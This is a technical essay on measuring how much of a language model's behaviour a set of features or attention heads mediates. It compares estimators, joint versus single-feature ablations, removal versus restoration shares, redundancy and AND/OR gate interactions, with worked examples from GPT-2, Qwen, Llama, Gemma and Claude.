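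Patching only some of the positions need not give a result of 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs of film reviews that differed in two words, an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the output about half as far as patching the whole layer. The result at such sites can also exceed 100%, and often does for directions trained to have a large effect.

A second check is to patch the set with its own values from the same run, which must give 0%. Passing both checks shows that the patching code works, but not that the prompts or features were well chosen.

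### Combining the prompt pairs

Averaging the shares of individual pairs gives great weight to pairs with a tiny total effect, as the tests of the indirect-object circuit showed. Suppose three pairs have total effects of 4, 4 and 0.2, and the set mediates 2, 2 and 0.3. Their individual shares are 50%, 50% and 150%. The overall share depends on the estimator:

| Estimator | Calculation | Share | Weight of the third pair |
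| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of ratios | (50% + 50% + 150%) / 3 | 83% | 33% |
| Ratio of means | (2 + 2 + 0.3) / (4 + 4 + 0.2) | 52% | 2.4% |
| Slope through the origin | (4·2 + 4·2 + 0.2·0.3) / (4² + 4² + 0.2²) | 50% | 0.1% |

The slope comes from a least-squares line through the origin, fitted to each pair's mediated effect plotted against its total effect. It equals the average of the individual shares, weighted by the squared total effects.

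The slope is particularly useful when total effects can be positive or negative. If two pairs have total effects of 3 and −3 and mediated effects of 1.5 and −1.5, the ratio of means is 0/0, but the slope is 50%. However, a few pairs with large effects can determine the slope. With total effects of 1 and 4 and a mediated effect of 1 in both pairs, the mean of ratios is 62.5%, the ratio of means is 40% and the slope is 29%. No estimator can fix this, because the set's share is 100% in one pair and 25% in the other.

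In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.83 over all 50,538 sentences, but only 0.53 over the 16,433 on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. The circuit worked well on about half of those sentences and failed almost completely on the rest, a split that can't be seen from the mean alone. Filtering removed the small denominators but also left an easier group of sentences, so 0.53 isn't simply a corrected version of 0.83. I would want to see the scatter plot before trusting either number.

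### Ten heads in 22 models

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) used the slope for an effect that can have either sign. He studied how a model's answer to one question ("Is chess a sport?") influences its answer to the next ("Is chess a game?"). He fixed the first answer to Yes or No, so that the two conversations differed in exactly one token, and measured the change in the log-odds of Yes on the second question. In Llama-3.1-8B, answering Yes to the first question made a Yes to the second less likely for about 81% of the question pairs.

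The 3,600 question pairs covered 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and lawyers. Armstrong divided the subjects into three groups of 40, one for each replication. In each replication, he chose attention heads using half of the subjects and tested them on the other half. He patched the ten highest-ranked heads from the Yes run into the No run at every position after the first answer. In a separate test, he knocked out the same heads and measured how much of the effect remained.

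| Model | Effect carried by the top ten heads | Effect left after knocking them out | Effect carried by ten random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 144% | −36% | −1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79% | 15% | −1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 42% | 55% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 28% | 75% | 0% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the heads produced 79% of the effect and knocking them out removed 85%, so the two tests gave roughly similar results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ten heads accounted for more than 100% of the effect because the other heads had the opposite effect.

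Armstrong concludes that larger models spread this mechanism over more heads. The decline from over 100% to 28% fits that conclusion, but part of it could come from using ten heads for every model, since ten heads are a much smaller fraction of a 72-billion-parameter model.

He also tested a single direction in the residual stream, calculated from the differences between the Yes and No runs on the selection half. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, removing this direction at every position over a band of layers left −3% to 15% of the effect, while removing a random direction left 75–106%. When he removed the direction in only one layer and only at the first answer, 16–88% of the effect remained, because part of the information had already reached later positions. The measured share can therefore depend heavily on where the researcher intervenes.

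Two checks gave the expected results. Swapping the answer's embedding, the vector the model starts with at that position, reproduced 99.6–101.1% of the effect. Removing the pair's own Yes–No difference at the answer token in every layer left between −0.3% and 0.4% of it.

But an intervention can pass such checks and still cause damage elsewhere. In Gemma-2-27B, removing the shared direction at every position multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 15.4. When Armstrong left the first token alone, the factor was only 1.1. Removing the direction still eliminated the effect he was studying, and the share was practically the same.

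### Intervals and random sets

If 30 of 600 test pairs are about chess, those 30 are not independent observations. Armstrong therefore calculated intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole subjects at random with replacement and recalculates the share from all their pairs. This is repeated 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Tanyel and Ayvaz likewise keep each prompt pair together with its mirror image, in which the two prompts are swapped.

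The numerator and denominator have to come from the same resample, because they vary together. With the three pairs from the estimator table, the ratio of means is between 50% and 59% in 26 of the 27 possible draws. In the remaining draw, the third pair comes up three times and the ratio is 150%. That draw has a probability of 3.7%, so the 95% interval extends from 50% to 150%. Three pairs are too few, but the same thing happens in larger samples if most of the total effects are close to zero.

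This interval assumes a fixed feature set. Measuring how much the share depends on the selection requires choosing a new set on new prompts, as Armstrong did in each of his three replications.

Random sets of the same size as the chosen set show what share to expect without selection. One random set isn't enough, because the share can vary widely. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, ten random heads carried 10% of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across the three replications. It would be better to draw a hundred random sets and report where the chosen set's share falls among theirs.

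With sparse-autoencoder features, a random control set matched only on the number of features is too easy to beat. So few of the MedGemma latents are active on a typical token that a random set of 20 has a 91% chance of containing no active ones, and patching it may have no effect. A fairer control draws from the features whose values differ between the clean and counterfactual runs, and matches the size of the change as well as the number of features.

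### The J-space

A set of features can have a large effect even if it makes up little of the model's internal state. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. The J-space consists of the vectors that combine a small number of them, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

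Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction is active in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed to "6". They solved for the two strengths together to avoid subtracting any overlap between the directions twice.

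This alone doesn't show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the vector. To test that, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that imply an unspoken concept, which gave them a vector for each concept without using the J-space. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately on 90 prompts. In a similar experiment, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it.

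| | Unspoken intermediate step | Naming an item from a category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-space part of the concept's variance | 10–15% | 6–7% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 61% | 59% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 28% | 5% |
| The same, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% | 0% |
| What counts as success | new answer ranks first | new item is in the top five |

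After the remainder is swapped, later layers can recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. To block this, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from the original run. The success rate then fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

The importance of the J-space depends heavily on the task. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions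 with an unspoken intermediate step to nearly zero, but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions.

These percentages are all success rates for swaps, not mediation shares, so the 61% and 28% are not portions of one total. As in the MedGemma experiment, a swap can move the logits a long way without changing the top answer.

The category experiment is also harder to interpret because Gurnee and colleagues rescaled both parts of the vector to the same length. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling made it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in the model. The comparison of 59% with 5% therefore shows which part has more effect at equal length, not how much each contributes at its natural strength.

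To get a share for the spider question, a researcher could pair it with a prompt of the same length that implies an ant. They would then patch the J-space part of each prompt into the other at its natural strength, and measure the logit of "8" minus the logit of "6".

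## Why single-feature rankings do not give the share

Before measuring a set, researchers usually test features one at a time. They patch one feature, record how much the output changes, and undo the patch before testing the next. The resulting ranking is the right tool for finding the single feature that matters most when the rest of the model stays intact.

A share measures the joint effect of a set of features, while a single-feature ranking scores each feature separately. Even if every score is exact, the sum of the top 20 scores can be far from the joint effect of those 20 features, and a different set of 20 can have a much larger joint effect.

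### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a model's output is 0.8·max(A, A′) + 0.2·B. All three features are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, so the total effect is 1. A and A′ are copies, and either one is enough to contribute the full 0.8.

| Features removed | Output | Removal share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0% |
| A′ | 1.0 | 0% |
| B | 0.8 | 20% |
| A and B | 0.8 | 20% |
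| A and A′ | 0.2 | 80% |
| A, A′ and B | 0 | 100% |

B ranks first, and the two copies tie for last with scores of zero. The top two features are therefore B and one of the copies, which have a joint share of 20%, although the two copies together have a share of 80%. The scores also sum to only 20%, while all three features have a joint share of 100%.

A greedy search, which removes the best feature and then tests the others again, does no better with two features, because once B is gone, removing A or A′ alone still has no further effect on the behaviour.

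Ranking by restoration detects the copies but doesn't account for their redundancy. Restoring either A or A′ alone gives 80%, and restoring B alone gives 20%. The top two features are therefore A and A′, which together still restore only 80%, while A and B would restore 100%.

### The expansion into interactions

The gap between the single effects and the joint effect has an exact formula. Write *R*(*S*) for the removal effect of a set *S*, which is the output of the clean run minus the output of the removal run. The interaction between two features is whatever their joint effect adds to their single effects:

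*I*(1, 2) = *R*(1, 2) − *R*(1) − *R*(2)

With three features, some of the joint effect may remain after subtracting the single effects and the three pair interactions. That remainder is the triple interaction:

*I*(1, 2, 3) = *R*(1, 2, 3) − [*R*(1) + *R*(2) + *R*(3)] − [*I*(1, 2) + *I*(1, 3) + *I*(2, 3)]

Larger groups work the same way, and rearranging gives the joint effect of the whole set:

*R*(*S*) = sum of single effects + sum of pair interactions + sum of triple interactions + … + the interaction of all members

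Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for any number of components. They write each interaction as a sum of measured outputs with alternating signs, and count how often each output occurs in the total. All the outputs cancel except the clean output and the output when all the components are removed together. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model, however nonlinear.

The interaction terms sum to the within-set interaction, which is the joint removal effect minus the sum of the single removal effects. In the example with copies, the single effects sum to 0.2, the pair A and A′ has an interaction of 0.8, and all other interactions are zero.

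Correcting for pairwise interactions is not always enough. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. If all three are 1 in the clean run, removing any one has no effect and removing any two reduces the output by 100%, so each of the three pairs has an interaction of 100%. Single effects and pairwise interactions alone would predict that removing all three reduces the output by 300%. The actual reduction is 100%, so the triple interaction is −200%.

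A set of 20 features has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million interactions in all, which is too many to measure separately. Calculating the share requires only the sum of the single-feature effects and all the interactions, and one joint intervention measures that sum.

The within-set interaction is positive when features can substitute for each other and negative when they form a chain. Suppose feature C influences the output only through feature D, and D depends only on C. Removing either one then eliminates 100% of the behaviour, so the single shares sum to 200% while the joint share is 100%. Summing single shares can therefore overestimate the joint share as well as underestimate it.

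### Eleven heads in GPT-2 small

The name-mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups are a real example of features that can replace each other. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set these heads to zero one at a time and then together, using indirect-object prompts. The intact model had a logit difference of 2.57 on these prompts.

| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Joint loss as a fraction of 2.57 |
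| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 11% |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 12% |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 51% |

The losses measured for each of the eleven heads separately add up to 0.67, or 26% of the logit difference, which is about half the loss measured for all eleven together. For a random set of the same size, the sum roughly matched the joint loss.

The table also shows that the interaction is mainly between the two groups. Within each group, the joint loss is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual losses. But removing both groups produces a loss of 1.30, which is 0.72 more than the two groups' joint losses added together. More than half of the loss therefore appears only when both groups are missing, and a researcher who measured the name movers as a set and then the backups as a set would miss it.

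Percentages of the intact logit difference, 2.57, are only a substitute for mediation shares. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and no counterfactual prompts, so their experiment has no total effect to divide by. Dividing by 2.57 instead treats a logit difference of zero as 0% of the behaviour, which is about right if the counterfactual prompt uses unrelated names but not if it swaps the names.

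Scores for single heads were a poor guide to which heads to include. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much removing each one changed the model's output distribution. None of the eight backup heads was in the top 20.

Elsewhere in the same circuit, the sum is too high. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads with their values from prompts with unrelated names, and the single removal effects that they report for the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66. Removing all 26 together lowered the logit difference by only 4.75. (Both numbers are larger than the total effect of about 3.6, which is possible because the other heads favour the wrong name once the circuit is gone.)

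The difference of −0.91 is a net figure that conceals large interactions in both directions. Two pairs that include the S-inhibition head 8.6 illustrate this:

- **Heads 8.6 and 5.5.** Their single effects are 1.21 and 1.08, and their interaction is −0.50. Removing both costs about 1.79, not 2.30. Head 5.5 works partly through the S-inhibition heads, so part of its effect is also part of theirs.
- **Heads 8.6 and 10.7.** Their single effects are 1.21 and −1.25, because removing the negative name mover 10.7 *improves* the output. The sum suggests that removing both would make almost no difference. But the interaction is +0.63, and removing both costs about 0.60. Without head 8.6, head 10.7 does only half as much harm, so removing it brings less benefit.

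Removing two MLPs together can also reduce performance by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which it should complete with a later year. Removing the second MLP (MLP 1, counting from zero) reduced performance by 0.374 and removing the third reduced it by 0.517, but removing both reduced it by 1.107, or 24% more than the sum. Removing the first MLP along with any one of the next three reduced performance by less than the sum, as one would expect if those three use its output.

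*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports deviations from additivity in both directions when pairs of heads or pairs of MLP layers were patched in GPT-2 small on tests of gender bias. The paper concludes that linear approximations don't hold in general, although some earlier work had found nearly additive effects.

### Single shares that sum to more than 100%

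Epidemiologists have the same problem when they calculate the proportion mediated separately for each of several mediators. The proportions sometimes sum to more than 100%. At least one of three things must then be true:

- Another mediator works in the opposite direction and has a negative proportion.
- The mediators affect one another, so the sum counts some paths twice. If smoking raises blood pressure, the path from smoking through blood pressure to a heart attack belongs to the effect of both mediators.
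- The mediators interact in their effect on the outcome. This can happen even if neither affects the other. The copies A and A′ are an example, with restoration shares of 80% each.

The sum of the individual effects is guaranteed to match the joint effect only if the mediators neither affect one another nor interact. In a transformer, later features generally depend on earlier ones, so a set that covers several layers is unlikely to meet the first condition. Features in the same layer can't affect one another at the same position, but they can still interact through later layers.

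A sum below 100% does not show that the scores are additive. In the example with copies, the removal shares sum to 20%. In other cases, positive and negative interactions can cancel, leaving a plausible total such as 90%.

One remedy is to add the mediators to the set one at a time and measure the joint effect after each addition. The increments always sum to the joint effect of the complete set, but they depend on the order. If we remove A before A′, A gets 0% and A′ gets 80%, and in the reverse order the numbers switch. Shapley values average the increments over all orders. The share of the complete set is the same in any order, so a researcher who only needs that share doesn't have to divide it among the mediators.

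### Removal and restoration rankings

Single features can also be ranked in two ways, by removal or by restoration. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of attention heads using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Correlation between rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
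| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

For subject-verb agreement, it hardly matters which ranking one uses. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium, the two rankings have little in common.

Individual heads in GPT-2 small show how large the disagreement can be. The ranks are out of 144:

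| Head | Role | Restoration effect (rank) | Removal effect (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |

Restoring head 9.9 (also written L9H9) alone recovers roughly 70% of the total effect, but removing it reduces the effect by only about 8%. Restoring it makes a big difference because nothing else brings "Mary" to the output in a run on the Alice prompt. Removing it matters less because other heads also copy "Mary" in the clean run. Head 9.6 has the second-largest restoration effect, yet the model does better without it.

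Heads 8.6 and 5.5 have the opposite pattern. They help steer the attention of the name movers. This steering has almost no effect on the logit difference when the prompt contains neither Mary nor John. In the clean run, the name movers depend on it, and removing either head lowers the logit difference by more than one logit.

A researcher who selects heads by removal effect tends to miss components that have substitutes. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by removal. Selecting by restoration tends to miss components that work only when others are active. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by removal, but only one does by restoration.

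### Gradient-based scores

Testing features one at a time takes at least one run per feature, which is slow for an autoencoder with 16,384 latents in every layer. Many researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, a method called attribution patching. A single backward pass through the model gives the slope of the output with respect to every feature. Each feature's score is then

score = (clean value − counterfactual value) × slope

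With zero ablation, the counterfactual value is zero and the score is simply the feature's value times the slope.

The gradient-based score is exact if the output changes linearly with the feature. Otherwise it can be far off, even for one feature. Suppose that a feature raises a logit difference from 0 to 6 and the output measure is the two-way probability. Removing the feature lowers this probability from 99.8% to 50%, a loss of 49.8 percentage points. But the probability curve is nearly flat at 6, so the gradient there predicts a loss of only 1.5 points. Some methods reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the feature's original value and its value after removal.

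Gradient scores also leave out interactions between features. If we approximate the joint effect of a set by slopes, we get exactly the sum of the members' scores. The approximation assumes this additivity, so the fact that the scores add up does not show that each one is a share of the behaviour.

Gong and colleagues prove that no method based on single features in the intact model can solve this problem in general. In a simplified version of their construction, the output is P + (1 − P)·K, where P is a primary feature and K is its backup. Both are 1 in the clean run. A third feature, N, is also 1 but has no influence on the output. Since P is 1, the slope of the output with respect to K is 1 − P = 0, and removing K changes nothing. K and N therefore have the same value, slope and removal effect, so any score calculated from these quantities must be the same for both. But once P has been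 removed, also removing K lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing N still has no effect.

The rankings of real heads were not much better. Gong and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 50% for a random ranking:

| Score | Probability that the backup ranks higher |
| --- | --- |
| Removal of single heads | 60% |
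| Gradient times value | 65% |
| Gradient averaged over five steps | 58% |
| Gradient with blocks of the model left out in turn | 67% |

Exact removal did no better than the gradients, so the gradients' imprecision was not the main problem. Both methods had measured heads only with the name movers present. When Gong and colleagues calculated the simple gradient score before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the change, the figure rose from 65% to 91%. This evidence comes from eight backup heads in one small model, but it agrees with the proof.

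### When a ranking is good enough

A single-feature ranking is enough if the question is about single features, for instance when an engineer plans to edit one feature and leave the rest alone. The ranking needs to be based on the same intervention as the edit, because a feature with a large restoration effect may have a small removal effect.

It is also good enough for estimating a share if interactions are negligible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an upper bound on the interaction between one component and the paths that bypass it:

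|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

Each change is the distance between a clean value and its counterfactual value, and the curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line. If the two prompts are nearly the same, both changes are small and so is their product. This fits the correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in a single word. If the later computation is linear over the relevant range, the interaction is zero even if the prompts are very different.

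Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found that every interaction was practically zero in 99 of them. A method that relies on single scores could therefore do well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

Agreement between the removal and restoration rankings is reassuring but doesn't prove that the scores can be added. In the example where the output needs any two of three features, removing or restoring a single feature has no effect, so the two rankings agree perfectly. But removing any two features eliminates the output.

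The most common legitimate use of a ranking is to shorten the list of candidates before a joint test, as Armstrong did with his top ten heads. Taking candidates from both the removal and the restoration ranking helps catch those that one ranking would miss. With sparse-autoencoder features, the list can also depend on the autoencoder. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares three families of autoencoders by zeroing features that respond to only one token. In two families, these features had clear effects of their own, while those in the third looked locally redundant, apparently because of how the autoencoders were trained. A feature's low score may therefore reflect the choice of autoencoder as much as the model.

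Another option is to search for a good set directly. Yan and colleagues gave each component an adjustable setting between its original value and its counterfactual value. They optimized all the settings together by gradient descent, with a penalty that gradually pushed each one to one value or the other. The gradients come from runs in which many components have changed, so the search can respond to interactions that a ranking leaves out. In GPT-2 medium, they report that the resulting sets had larger effects than the top-ranked components, and nearly as large as sets from a greedy search, which took 229 times as long.

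However the researcher chooses the set, she has to measure its share jointly on new prompts. If she already has the ranking, comparing the result with the sum of the single effects requires no further measurements. A large gap means that the features interact. A small gap could mean that they don't interact or that their interactions cancel. Splitting the set in half at random a few times and checking whether the joint effects of the two halves add up to that of the whole can help distinguish these cases.

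## Why redundancy gives one set several shares

Joint intervention changes all members of a set in the same run, so it accounts for interactions within the set but not for those between the set and the rest of the model. The latter can give the same set a removal share of 0% and a restoration share of 100%, even with the same prompts, output measure and replacement values.

### Full and partial redundancy

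Suppose a model's output is 1 if feature A or feature B is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both features are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run, so the total effect is 1. The set consists of A alone. Removing A from the clean run leaves the output at 1, because B is still 1, so A's removal share is 0%. Restoring A in the counterfactual run raises the output from 0 to 1, so its restoration share is 100%. B alone has the same two shares.

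Most real features can replace each other only in part. A simple model of partial redundancy is the output min(1, 0.7A + 0.7B), in which each feature can supply 0.7 but the output can't exceed 1:

| A | B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A reduces the behaviour by 0.3, and restoring A alone brings back 0.7. A's share is therefore 30% by removal and 70% by restoration. The set-rest interaction, which is the removal effect minus the restoration effect, is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

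The total effect has three parts: 0.3 that needs A, 0.3 that needs B, and 0.4 that either one can supply alone. A's removal share counts only the part that needs A, so it is 0.3. Its restoration share also counts the 0.4, so it is 0.7.

A and B may still carry different information. They could detect unrelated things that both push the output towards its limit. The limit can even come from the output measure. In the earlier example with a logit difference of 4, the contributions added up exactly in logits, but the removal and restoration shares were 21% and 79% in probability, so it is worth calculating both shares in logits before calling a set redundant.

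Averages over prompts can also mislead. Suppose that only A drives the output on 30% of the prompts, only B does on another 30%, and either one is enough on the remaining 40%. A's average removal share is again 30% and its average restoration share 70%, although no single prompt has a removal share of 30%. A plot of the individual prompt pairs would show the difference. Such variation is common in the indirect-object circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that for 22 of its 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoration effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of the mean.

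### Where the gap comes from

The general result needs only the four runs. As before, *Y*(*p*, *s*) is the output for prompt *p* when the set has the values *s*, with 1 for clean and 0 for counterfactual. In the removal run, *Y*(1, 0), everything except the set follows the clean prompt. Comparing this run with the counterfactual run therefore gives the restoration effect of the rest of the model. The three quantities are:

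- Restoration effect of the set = *Y*(0, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)
- Restoration effect of the rest = *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)
- Set-rest interaction = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 1) + *Y*(0, 0)

When we add them up, all terms cancel except *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), which is the total effect. In the example with partial redundancy, the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this result for a single component of a transformer, building on a decomposition that VanderWeele developed for epidemiology. The same algebra works for a set of any size.

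Dividing by the total effect gives two useful formulas:

- Removal share − restoration share = set-rest interaction / total effect
- Removal share of the set = 100% − restoration share of the rest

According to the second formula, A has a removal share of 0% in the OR example because B has a restoration share of 100%. A low removal share therefore shows that the rest of the model can produce nearly all of the behaviour without the set, not that the set is weak.

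The name-mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small has such a gap, with a restoration share of about 72% and a removal share of about 8%. Its interaction with the rest of the model is −2.281. Head 9.9 can produce 72% of the effect without the clean values of the rest of the model, and the rest can produce 92% without head 9.9. These two shares sum to 164% because much of the effect is counted in both.

### When the share has a single value

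Each of these interventions has a definite effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that an effect in causal mediation analysis has a unique value once the model and the intervention are fully specified. But the measurement can't establish that a component with a large effect is the only place where the mechanism is, since other components may be sufficient too.

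The phrase "the share of A" is ill-defined because removal and restoration give the set A the same share only if the interaction between A and the rest is zero. The interaction is guaranteed to be zero if either A or the rest is the same in both runs, or if their effects on the output are additive.

A third feature helps to show which interactions matter. Let the output be 0.8·min(1, 0.7A + 0.7B) + 0.2C, with all three features at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the counterfactual run:

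| Set | Removal share | Restoration share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 24% | 56% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| A and C | 44% | 76% |
| A and B | 80% | 80% |

Grouping A with B closes the gap between the two shares, because both interventions change the two features together. The features overlap as much as before, but the overlap is now inside the set. Grouping A with C raises both shares by 20 percentage points but leaves the gap at 32 points, because B is still outside the set.

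In general, restoring the features of one layer turns the counterfactual output into the clean output, and this change can be written as a sum of terms. Each feature contributes its own restoration effect, each pair contributes whatever the two restore together beyond their single effects, and larger groups contribute further terms. A set's restoration effect includes only the terms whose members are all in the set, while its removal effect includes every term with at least one member in the set. The gap between the shares therefore consists of the interactions between features inside the set and features outside it.

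If the features in a set don't interact with anything outside it, the set has one share. Its two shares can also be equal when such interactions exist but cancel, so equal shares show only that the *net* interaction is zero. In the earlier example where the output needs any two of three features, both shares of a single feature are 0%, even though that feature determines the entire output when exactly one of the other two is clean.

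### Features that need each other

If the output is 1 only when A and B are both 1, the gap has the opposite sign. Removing A eliminates the output, so its removal share is 100%. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is missing, so its restoration share is 0%. The interaction is +1. As with redundancy, dependence can be partial:

| Relation | Output | Removal share of A | Restoration share of A | Interaction |
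| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either is enough | A or B | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| Partial redundancy | min(1, 0.7A + 0.7B) | 30% | 70% | −0.4 |
| Additive | 0.5A + 0.5B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Partial dependence | 0.2A + 0.2B + 0.6AB | 80% | 20% | +0.6 |
| Both are needed | A and B | 100% | 0% | +1 |

S-inhibition head 8.6 resembles the last row in that it restores almost nothing on its own. Almost all of its removal share of about 34% comes from its interaction with the rest of the model, which is +1.236.

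Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe these relations as logic gates. Components that send their outputs to the same receiver form an AND gate if the receiver needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up. Chen, Yang and colleagues show that a search by removal finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of OR gates, while a search by restoration finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of AND gates.

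Their toy circuit has one gate of each kind. A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. The smallest set that can produce the full output by itself is A₁, A₂ and either input of the OR gate, for example A₃. The smallest set whose removal eliminates the output is A₃, A₄ and either input of the AND gate, for example A₁. The mediation shares of these two sets follow directly:

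| Set | Removal share | Restoration share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 50% | 100% |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 100% | 50% |

Both sets have three members, and each could appear in a paper as accounting for 100% of the behaviour.

To find such gates in GPT-2 small, Chen, Yang and colleagues searched for circuits on the indirect-object task once by removal and once by restoration. They classified a connection as an input of an AND gate if only the removal search found it, of an OR gate if only the restoration search found it, and of an ADDER gate if both did. They then removed one or two connections to the same receiver. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing a single connection had little effect. The inputs of OR gates came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND gates typically combined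 different functions.

OR gates may also explain why searches by removal find different circuits with different random seeds, since such a search can keep either input. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this with Edge Pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep. At 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, two circuits found by removal alone differed on about 90 more connections, on average, than two found by combining removal and restoration.

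The gate labels are less exact than they sound because they depend on the threshold, the smallest effect for which a search keeps a connection. In the example with partial redundancy, A has shares of 30% and 70%. Both searches would find A at a threshold of 20%, which would make it an ADDER input, but only the restoration search would find it at 50%, which would make it an OR input. Chen, Yang and colleagues matched the two circuits by their number of connections to limit mislabelling, but a partly redundant feature still doesn't fit into one category. The two percentages are more useful than the label to anyone who needs a share.

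The sign of the interaction isn't enough to identify a gate either. Like head 8.6, the negative name mover 10.7 has a positive interaction with the rest of the model (+0.365), but it isn't a useful component that needs other components to work. Restoring it alone lowers the logit difference by 1.614, and the positive interaction only means that it lowers the difference by less in the clean run.

### Joint effects below the sum

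Some papers use "redundancy" for any ablation whose joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects, in either direction. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-expression data from individual cells. He set groups of sparse-autoencoder features to zero and measured how features in a later layer changed. The joint effect was about 74% of the sum of the single effects for pairs of features, and 59% for triples from the same biological pathway. He concludes that redundancy increases with group size.

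When two features can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing both has a larger effect than the two single removals added together. In the example with partial redundancy, each single removal has an effect of 0.3 and the joint removal has an effect of 1, which is 167% of the sum. In an AND relation, where the behaviour needs both features, removing either one has an effect of 1 and so does removing both, so the joint effect is 50% of the sum. With three features that must all be present, it is 33%.

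The ratio can also fall below 100% if the output measure has a floor. For example, a later feature that has already fallen to zero can't fall any further.

Kendiukhov removed features from Geneformer and found that removing them together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases. From this he infers that the model has no logic gates that require several features at the same time. But such AND gates would make the joint effect smaller than the sum, which he found in 94% of cases. We would expect joint effects larger than the sum from features that can replace each other, so his data show little sign of this kind of redundancy. Geneformer is not a language model, but the same arithmetic applies to language models.

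The direction of the intervention matters here too. In the example with partial redundancy, A and B each restore 0.7 alone and 1 together, which is 71% of the sum of their separate effects. A ratio of about 70% can therefore indicate redundancy in a restoration experiment and dependence in a removal experiment.

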